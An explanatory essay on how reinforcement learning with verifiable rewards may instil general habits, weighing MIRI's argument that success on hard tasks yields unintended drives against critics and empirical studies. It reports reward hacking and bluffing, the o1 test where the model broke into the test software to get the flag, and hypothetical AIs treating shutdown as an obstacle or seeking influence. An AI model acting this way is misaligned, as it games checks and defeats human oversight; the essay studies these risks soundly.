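# How habits learned on easy training problems may carry over to much harder tasks

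## How models are trained on problems with checkable answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and AI agents that write software or carry out research for hours with little supervision. In one of the later stages of training, the model attempts math and programming problems, a program checks each answer, and an algorithm makes whatever led to the correct answers more likely.

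This training may teach models general habits, such as persisting after a failure or looking for a shortcut, as well as answers. If so, those habits reappear in work that is much harder than the training problems and quite unlike them, possibly along with goals that nobody intended.

### From raw text to checked answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network a very large body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. The result is a base model, which continues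 whatever text it receives. Its training text contains both careful derivations and confident bluffs, so it can continue a mathematics problem with either.

A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions like it. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further to imitate chosen example answers. The procedure is nearly the same as pretraining, since the algorithm still raises the probability of every token in the example, but a person or a stronger model has to write the examples first.

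Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. Developers supply problems and a way to check results, such as a known solution in mathematics or a set of tests in programming. The model writes its own attempt, usually with long intermediate reasoning, called the "chain of thought", before the answer. In the standard definition, given in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a verifier returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to maximise the average reward.

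The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described a large public example in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without fine-tuning it first. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended on the final answer and a prescribed layout, and the researchers did not constrain the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it went back over earlier steps more often, frequently using the word "wait". The researchers had given it no demonstrations of re-checking, though the pretraining text must have contained many.

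### One update, worked through

DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Take one problem and let the model attempt it eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose two attempts are correct. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

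- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm then applies an attempt's weight to every token in it. A positive weight makes each token more probable at its position, and a negative weight makes it less probable. Other terms in the formula limit how much a single update can change the model. For example, the eight attempts might go as follows.

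| Attempt | What the model wrote | Reward | Weight on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved the equation, then put the result back in to check it | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Guessed from the format of the question, which called for a small whole number | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Checked each step, then miscopied the final number | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 8 | Went wrong early | 0 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces each token of the guess exactly as strongly as each token of the checked solution. It also discourages the careful work in attempt 3, along with the mistake that made its answer wrong. The model can learn habits and shortcuts along with the answers because the calculation doesn't separate the method from the result.

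One lucky guess has little effect by itself, because training depends on the pattern over many groups of attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update on a problem points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one, with a size equal to the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore strengthens a habit only to the extent that it appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. If working a problem through succeeds 90% of the time and guessing succeeds 20% of the time, training favours working it through. On a problem so hard that working it through succeeds only 5% of the time, while guessing still succeeds 20% of the time, training favours guessing.

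When all eight attempts are correct or all eight are incorrect, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems to calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. A model can therefore learn through RLVR only from problems it already solves sometimes, which is one reason the training problems are easy compared with the work developers have in mind. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, giving weights of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example, but the guess and the checked solution still get the same weight.

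### What the reward leaves out

Models often reach correct answers through bad reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model inspect three other models' correct attempts at a set of mathematics problems. It flagged invalid reasoning, such as a guessed answer or skipped steps, in 20% to 40% of them. When the researchers trained a mid-sized model with RLVR, its accuracy climbed steadily, but the flawed share of its correct attempts stayed near 30%. These shares may be too high, because the researchers also found that many models are over-critical as judges. But penalising the flagged attempts like wrong ones improved the trained model's results on AIME, which suggests that at least some of the flagged flaws were real.

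Other evidence is more favorable to the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that sound reasoning became more common among correct answers from the earliest steps of training, although a substantial fraction of responses remained flawed. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that the quality of reasoning improved on problems the model could learn, but stayed low on many of the others even when the final answer was right, which is roughly what one would expect if the model sometimes guessed correctly.

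Finished models show a similar pattern. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined frontier models on hard science and mathematics questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct were reached by guessing, enumeration or numerical search instead of the derivation the question called for. This was rare on common problems (2.2%) and frequent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions (37.4%). The study examined models only after training, so it does not show whether rewards for final answers taught them to do this.

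One remedy is to grade the reasoning steps as well. *DeepSeekMath* tried this, using a second model to score each step, and it worked better than scoring final answers alone. But DeepSeek-AI didn't use neural graders to train R1-Zero, because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

Reward hacking means getting the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls. The robot can earn it by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under the tables. Language models may exploit formatting instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training that rewards both a correct answer and placing the answer in a box. If the problems are too hard and boxing is easy, the model learns to produce confident, well-formatted wrong answers.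 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal criterion, taken from work published in 2022, by which a measured reward is hackable if it scores one behaviour above another that is better by the true objective. By that criterion, a reward for final answers is hackable wherever a guess scores higher than honest work.

### Four senses of "harder"

The tasks that matter most in practice are harder than the training problems. They can be harder in at least four ways, and evidence about one kind of difficulty does not establish what happens with the others.

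A model trained on school algebra may later be given olympiad algebra problems, which are harder but have the same type of answer, checked in the same way. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalisation when training on easier problems improves performance on harder ones.

A task can also be longer. Translating a large program into another programming language involves thousands of edits, most of them simple, and an early mistake may spoil much of the later work.

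The task may also belong to a different field. Practice in algebra has no obvious bearing on drafting a short contract, even though that task is neither long nor especially difficult. Any change that training in one field causes in another is called cross-domain transfer.

Finally, neither a program nor a person can reliably grade the results of some tasks. For example, a recommendation about which of several research directions to fund might fit on a page, and ten years later people may still disagree about whether it was right.

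For some problems, a checker can confirm only some of the possible answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which tests can never fully establish. The model received a reward of *b* for answering "correct", without any check, and *r* for a confirmed failure. If a model's proposed failures hold up with probability *p*, an honest attempt at a buggy program receives an average reward of *p* × *r*, while bluffing by answering "correct" always receives *b*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so if *b* and *r* were equal, bluffing would bring it a higher average reward. Across seven settings, which included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started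 with *p* × *r* above *b* ended in wholesale bluffing. In six of the seven, runs that started with *p* × *r* far enough below *b* did. Some runs that started just below *b* did not, because the models became good enough at finding real failures before bluffing had replaced honest attempts.

Researchers measure the difficulty of problems of the same kind in several ways. Some use human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or the number of steps in its solution. Others use how often models fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* labelled a question easy if a single model succeeded in at least one of 64 attempts. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected results from more than 4,000 models on each of six test sets and applied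 item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. The resulting difficulty scores had little or no correlation with most of the human measures. Studies of how far skills carry over may therefore be testing different things if one defines "easy" training problems by school grade and another by failure rate.

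### Capability, propensity and goal

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A common measure of capability is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. Pass@k can therefore reveal a skill that the model seldom uses. When *k* is large, a model may also succeed by a lucky guess, at least in mathematics, where wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school-level test set. For 24 of the 25 such problems that their base model had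 solved, at least one attempt contained a sound derivation.

More capability generally helps, but too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a very cautious system and a reckless one will miss it. Persistence is also a propensity. A model that gives up at the first error finishes little, while one that never gives up may keep working on a task it should have handed back.

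A goal is more specific. It is an outcome that a model's behaviour keeps steering towards as circumstances change, so that when one route closes, the model tries another. This definition describes behaviour and implies nothing about what the model feels or wants. For example, an agent might make forty attempts to get a failing test to pass. If it is equally persistent on any task, persistence is enough to explain the attempts. If it stops as soon as the test passes by any means, legitimate or not, its behaviour looks more like pursuit of the goal of a passing test. Such a goal need not come from a faulty reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training, could occur even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

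Researchers disagree about which of these things RLVR changes, and there are three main views. The first is that a model that becomes good at solving problems also acquires general drives. The second is that training selects among habits the model already had from pretraining. The third is that training shapes a general character, which then affects how the model behaves in every subject.

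## The view that success at problem-solving brings general drives with it

The best-known defenders of the first view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Part of their case concerns training, and readers can assess it separately from that conclusion. They hold that a machine that becomes good at solving hard problems also becomes driven, even if nobody intended that.

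### Why hard problems would select for drive

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has to cure Alzheimer's disease. They say it could "possibly" succeed without a strong tendency to persist through roadblocks, or without working out for itself what it needs to know and which experiments to run, since a simple drug might turn out to work. They think this is less likely for cancer and least likely for ageing, which seem to them to need a dogged and strategic system with a very deep understanding of biochemistry. They argue that AI companies will keep pushing towards problems of this kind, and that training for success will favour systems that keep at them, so the "driven" behavior "comes automatically" without anyone adding it on purpose.

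RLVR will strengthen persistence if the model succeeds more often when it returns to a problem after a dead end than when it stops. But the model could learn to persist only on algebra problems or on any task, and the reward doesn't determine which.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the more general habit. In *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, they explain why by comparing two drivers. One memorises the turns from A to B, such as a sharp left at the gas station, while the other learns the street map. Both reach B, but only the second can plot a route to somewhere new. Similarly, a system that faces varied problems does better with a model of its surroundings and a method of searching for plans than with memorised recipes, and it can then use that method to pursue other goals.

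They treat wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat holds a house within a range of temperatures, but if its sensor sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. An animal behaves more as though it wants something the more kinds of obstacle it can get around. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp repeated the whole routine, and Fabre reported doing this forty times. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. They speculate that a beaver can treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work, and can fetch different twigs if the first ones are rotten.

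The main precedent Yudkowsky and Soares give is human desire. Prehistoric people who actively pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who sat idle, so natural selection produced creatures that doggedly pursue many desires. It did not produce a single overriding desire for descendants, because separate desires for things like hot meals served well enough until people became clever enough to build a rich civilisation and invent birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that selection for success produces drives, and that these drives need not match what the selection was for. They don't expect an AI to feel anything like human determination, and they point out that the chess computer Deep Blue played without a human passion for the game.

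### What "wanting" means here

In 2023, Soares defined an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviourist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. In an example Soares credits to Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to talk about its goals if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

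At the time, AI systems did badly at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long task fully in advance. A biologist writing a complete research plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and more branches for whatever each result suggested. It is far easier to keep the goal in mind and work out the next step as results come in. A system that changed goals at each obstacle would seldom reach the one it started with.

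Soares's second claim, for which he acknowledged giving less argument, was that the target does not have to be the one the developers trained for or asked for. He thought it more likely to be a mix of things that had merely correlated with success during training. An AI of this kind, working on problems much harder than any it had met before, would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

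Soares called the link between success at long tasks and wanting almost tautological. On his definition it nearly is, because a system that reliably finishes long and surprising tasks does keep returning to a target. But this shows only that the system pursues the task while working on it. The definition leaves open whether the system pursues anything else or continues after the task ends, so the claim that it has general drives needs a different kind of support.

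### From hard science to unintended goals

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen set out the reasoning premise by premise in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). Both worked at MIRI but wrote on their own behalf.

They begin by defining a hard task as one with a vast number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. People can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it, and the obstacles are new and varied. Their central example is the Manhattan Project, and another is a cure for cancer. They accept that much useful work, including simple programming, lacks these features, and that an AI could do such work safely.

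Their next premise is that an AI able to do hard tasks is "approximately consequentialist", which means that its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about outcomes. No system can have memorised a response to every obstacle, so it must work out responses as the obstacles appear. What the successful responses have in common is that they still lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen make this precise with mutual information (MI), a measure of how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

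MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. In other words, once an observer knows how things turned out, knowing how the AI got there adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. "The patient has no cancer cells left" is a goal of this type. With a rule such as "never state a falsehood", the dependence runs the other way. Once the observer knows what the AI said, the later consequences add almost nothing about whether it kept the rule.

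They expect powerful AI systems to combine goals and rules, with the goals driving most of the problem-solving. They also stress the word "approximately", since people often give up before they succeed and have still reshaped the world. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fitted the description on tasks close to its training but often did not when it met new obstacles.

Hard science also requires an AI to learn things its training did not cover. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. If people chose everything the AI learned, the work would go little faster than human research, so Barnett and Gillen expect the AI to direct its own learning. Its knowledge and abilities will then come to differ from those it had when developers trained and tested it.

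Their last premise about training is that rewarding behaviour does not fix which goals a system pursues, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. One of their examples closely resembles RLVR. Developers train an AI to solve puzzles, but the program that checks the solutions can be hacked. The developers notice the hacks and penalise them, and the AI stops. It may have acquired something like a moral constraint, or it may have acquired a false belief that hacking doesn't work, in which case it may start again once it learns that hacking does work. In another example, developers train an AI to make money legally and penalise it when it steals. The AI may learn to value honest earnings, or it may learn to value money and, separately, to reject actions that look like stealing. In the second case, it might pay someone else to break the law.

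An AI can also come to value useful means as ends. For example, an AI that runs a factory benefits from influence over the employees, so training might leave it placing some value on influence for its own sake. Nobody would notice until the AI had a chance to gain far more influence than the job required.

These examples show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals, but not how probable the bad ones are. Barnett and Gillen describe many ways for training to go wrong and note that one is enough, but the likelihood of each depends on which goals training tends to produce, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this matters. They also think that parts of their report likely contain mistakes, and that these could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically.

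### Which steps are empirical

The full argument combines claims that evidence could overturn with one that follows almost entirely from a definition.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Hard tasks contain obstacles that nobody can list in advance | Empirical, with good support from the history of large research projects |
| A system that succeeds anyway keeps steering towards an outcome | Nearly true by definition, given what Soares means by "wanting" |
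| Rewarding success makes such steering more common | Empirical, and to be expected wherever persistence pays off on the training problems |
| The habit carries over to tasks unlike the training problems | Empirical |
| The system has goals of its own, beyond what a user asks for | Empirical |
| Those goals differ from the intended ones | Partly an argument from the number of goals that fit the same behaviour, and partly an empirical question about which of them training favours |

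Someone could accept the first three claims and still doubt the rest. Researchers have begun to test the remaining claims with experiments on persistence and on learned goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a single incident.

### The o1 incident

In 2024 OpenAI published the system card, or safety test report, for o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In one test, a capture-the-flag contest, o1 had to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Because of a fault, the target system was not running, so o1 could not win in the way the testers had planned. It looked for another route, found a way into the software that ran the test, and started an altered copy of the target that gave it the flag.

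Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that o1's developers had trained it to solve generic puzzles, not to be a hacker. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky had already written that "it's all just general intelligence at work". He argued that no equally simple version of o1 would answer difficult questions by trying, reflecting, backing up and trying again, yet decline to fight its way past a broken service.

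The incident shows that a model trained to reason kept going after an obstacle its testers hadn't foreseen, and left the intended route to do so. Establishing that reinforcement learning was the cause would require a comparison with the same model before that training. The model could also have learned this behavior from its pretraining text, which must have contained many accounts of people repairing broken software and winning such contests. The incident also isn't evidence that o1 had a goal of its own, since the testers had told it to get the flag.

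One reply is that such a move is normal in capture-the-flag challenges, which reward entrants for getting into systems by unexpected routes. Altering a service and restarting it could well be the intended solution to one of them. Unless the rules forbade it, o1 may simply have been doing what the contest called for. This reply makes the incident much less shocking, but it doesn't change the narrower observation that the model persisted.

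A more far-reaching reply is that developers may be able to separate ability from relentlessness. An agent working on a problem repeatedly chooses its next action, and one option is to give up. Developers could reward it for giving up when people would have wanted it to, and critics of Yudkowsky expect that lesson to generalise without much loss of performance elsewhere. They add that businesses would rather buy an agent that explains why it can't reach a goal than one that reaches it by alarming means. Yudkowsky answers that an easygoing AI that can't solve hard problems is not the most profitable one possible, so companies will keep trying to build a more profitable one. The two sides therefore disagree about how much success on hard problems a model loses when it learns to give up, which can be measured.

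### Goals that come from the prompt

Critics of Soares raised a different objection in 2023. A language model asked how to achieve X will propose sensible steps and adapt them to obstacles, and it will do the same for Y if asked about Y instead. By Soares's definition, the model wants X, but only while someone is asking for it. Arguments about danger require a stronger kind of wanting, which developers can neither choose nor discover by testing.

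One critic pointed to the AI agents of the time. People had written the instructions that kept these agents on their tasks, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in the chain of thought. Such an agent was like an employee who can help complete a long project without having long-term aims, because a manager looks after the longer term while the employee thinks only about today's work.

A defender replied that Soares had claimed only that doing long tasks and wanting things go together. The defender considered it a separate question whether people can see and control what the AI wants, and agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt asked for would be very safe. The critic conceded that the reassurance would no longer hold if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's ability came from it.

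RLVR is reinforcement learning of this sort, so the objection has less force for heavily trained models than it had for the agents of 2023, though it still has some. Each training problem states its own goal, and a model that pursued a fixed aim regardless of the problem would score badly. The reward most directly favours pursuing whatever the problem asks for. A goal that stayed the same across problems could survive training only if it helped with most of them, or at least did little harm. Getting the checker to accept the answer is an obvious candidate. One of the critics had similarly argued that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to have reward, or something that regularly accompanies it, as a goal. On that account, long tasks aren't the source of the problem, and each newly trained model provides some evidence about it.

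### Bounded games

A chess program plans many moves ahead and finds an answer to every defence, but it does nothing if someone tips over the board. A system can skilfully pursue an outcome within a game without pursuing anything outside it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *The Road to Wanting*, where they describe Deep Blue as steering the chessboard and warn against imagining that it wanted its builders to become famous. Soares counted chess as a limited form of wanting.

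Proponents of this view reply that the obstacles in hard real-world tasks aren't confined to a game. Barnett and Gillen give the example of a designer building a fusion rocket, who has to test whether the steel is good enough and, depending on the results, renegotiate with the supplier or find another. A system that can do such work must be able to act on whatever part of the world stands in the way. Some people hope to avoid this by building an "oracle", which would only answer questions and leave the acting to people. But to design a working fusion plant, an oracle would have to foresee obstacles and revise its plans to get around them, which may involve much the same search for solutions.

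This is a good answer for systems that developers train on open-ended work. It is less convincing for mathematics, where only the text of the attempt affects the reward, unless the checker has a flaw. For practice at mathematics to produce drives to act on the world, steering would have to be one general skill, as it is for the driver with the map, and the habit of using it would also have to carry over. The o1 incident offers limited evidence for this, because acting on the computer system is part of the task in a hacking contest.

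Some game-playing programs ease off once they are sure of winning, though Yudkowsky has argued that a chess program that let its opponent have a pawn or two at that point would be no simpler to build than one that didn't. The developers of HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, rewarded it only for winning. They found that it did not take the quickest path to a certain victory, and that penalising long routes either had no effect or made it play worse. The Go program AlphaGo often threw away points late in a game it was sure to win, and finished half a point ahead. These programs had no drive to win faster or by more than the reward required, which counts against the idea that training produces limitless effort. They did go on winning, however, so training may still produce steady pursuit of the rewarded outcome.

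### Could any observation count against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) attack the whole approach. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that the book's main chapter on misaligned goals contains a long fictional dialogue between aliens and a story about an invented AI company, but effectively no empirical research. They argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions about superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones.

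Matthew Barnett and colleagues also deny that the available evidence supports this view. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues think these look like human failings and are rare. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model trained to appear friendly, and that many possible goals could produce it. Their critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific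 evidence.

The comparison exposes a weakness in arguments that only count the goals compatible with good behaviour. But it also makes AI look more trustworthy than the evidence supports, because people know much more about why colleagues bring in cookies than about what reinforcement learning does to a neural network.

They reject the evolutionary precedent because natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas the algorithm that trains a neural network adjusts every weight directly. They think training is closer to the way a person learns from a culture. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. If this is right, developers should get roughly what they train for, and the mismatch between human desires and reproduction is weak evidence about AI.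 But direct control over the weights helps only if the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad, and in RLVR a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Readers of the essay objected that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of evidence today proves little. This is a fair defence of the predictions about superintelligence, but it also means nobody can test them yet. The claims about drives can be tested now, because Soares tied wanting to success at long tasks, and AI agents already work for hours with little supervision. If the stronger reading of his claim is correct, the want-like behaviour should be visible in these agents.

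One critic tried to arrange such a test in 2023. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop, and, if that happened, an 85% chance that AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Others replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about this last condition, and that nobody knew how to measure it. Researchers can measure persistence more easily by giving a model an unfamiliar task that it cannot finish as asked, both before and after reinforcement learning, and recording whether it stops, asks for help or looks for a workaround.

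## The view that training selects among habits the model already had

On the second view, a model learns its ways of solving problems from pretraining text, and RLVR mainly changes how often it uses each of them. A trained model that keeps working after a dead end is doing more of something it could already do, so explaining its behaviour doesn't require assuming that training gave it a new drive.

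### Habits that nobody demonstrated

DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems at first to count against this view, because it began to re-check its work although nobody had shown it how. Its developers had left worked solutions out of its training because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it would discover. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces the model's attempt, partway through training, to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring repeatedly to get a fourth-degree equation, the model wrote "Wait, wait", noted an "aha moment" and went back to the beginning.

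But the model may have learned this habit in pretraining, since base models sometimes go back over their reasoning too. When Yue and colleagues searched through 2,048 attempts by a base model at the hardest AIME 2024 questions, the correct solutions tended to be long and reflective. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Its developers hadn't asked for that either, and it seems more likely to have come from bilingual pretraining text than to have been discovered during reinforcement learning.

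### One training method, two models

If these habits come from pretraining, models with different pretraining should respond differently to the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

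The researchers had a language model look for four habits in the attempts: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning began, and its scores rose as it checked and backtracked more. Llama rarely checked or backtracked at any stage. A Llama model with 70 billion weights instead of 3 billion showed more of the habits overall, but it still backtracked little.

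To find out whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. Longer answers alone didn't explain this, because fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well as correct solutions.

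When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. When the examples paired either setting subgoals or working backwards only with backtracking, training kept that habit. Whether training keeps a habit therefore depends partly on which other habits the model could use.

Gandhi and colleagues also changed the pretraining. They had found that even mathematical web pages seldom contain checking or backtracking. They prepared two 8.3-million-token sets of mathematical text, one with many examples of these habits and one with almost none, and continued Llama's pretraining separately on each. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, while the model trained on the second improved little.

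These interventions are the best causal evidence for the selection view, though they cover one puzzle and small models. They show that reinforcement learning is far more productive when a model already has the habits, but they leave open whether Llama would have developed them in a longer run.

### More attempts, fewer solved problems

If RLVR enables a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model no matter how many attempts each gets. Yue and colleagues compared the two on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

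Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model solves only A. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

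They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This analysis covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

The small size of these networks doesn't explain the limit, since they can learn new ways of reasoning that ordinary RLVR did not teach them. Yue and colleagues examined another model with the same base, which its developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. This model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts.

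*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the distribution of models' outputs but did not reshape their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

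However, pass@k counts solved problems, and a model may solve the same problem in several ways. Researchers have to identify these strategies to learn whether training selects among them.

### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they collected 16 answers from the model before training and 16 after. A language model described the method behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, without knowing which answers came from the trained model. Solving an equation and searching through all the cases counted as different methods, but doing the same calculation by hand or in code did not.

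After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The drop of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One programming question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, the 16 answers used three strategies, and eight of the answers kept a sorted list and searched it for the nearest values. After training, all 16 answers did this.

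Training on mathematics changed performance in other fields too, often in opposite directions for different models. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems and obtained these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
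| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The two models aren't perfectly comparable, because Google had already fine-tuned this Gemma model to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore come from learning to answer in a usable form. But Qwen also did worse on some tasks after training. In one, the correct response was a single request to a tool for five facts about axolotls, which Qwen made before training. After training, it made the same request but then requested the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the answer failed. Continuing after a first step may help in mathematics, but in this task the first step was already the complete answer.

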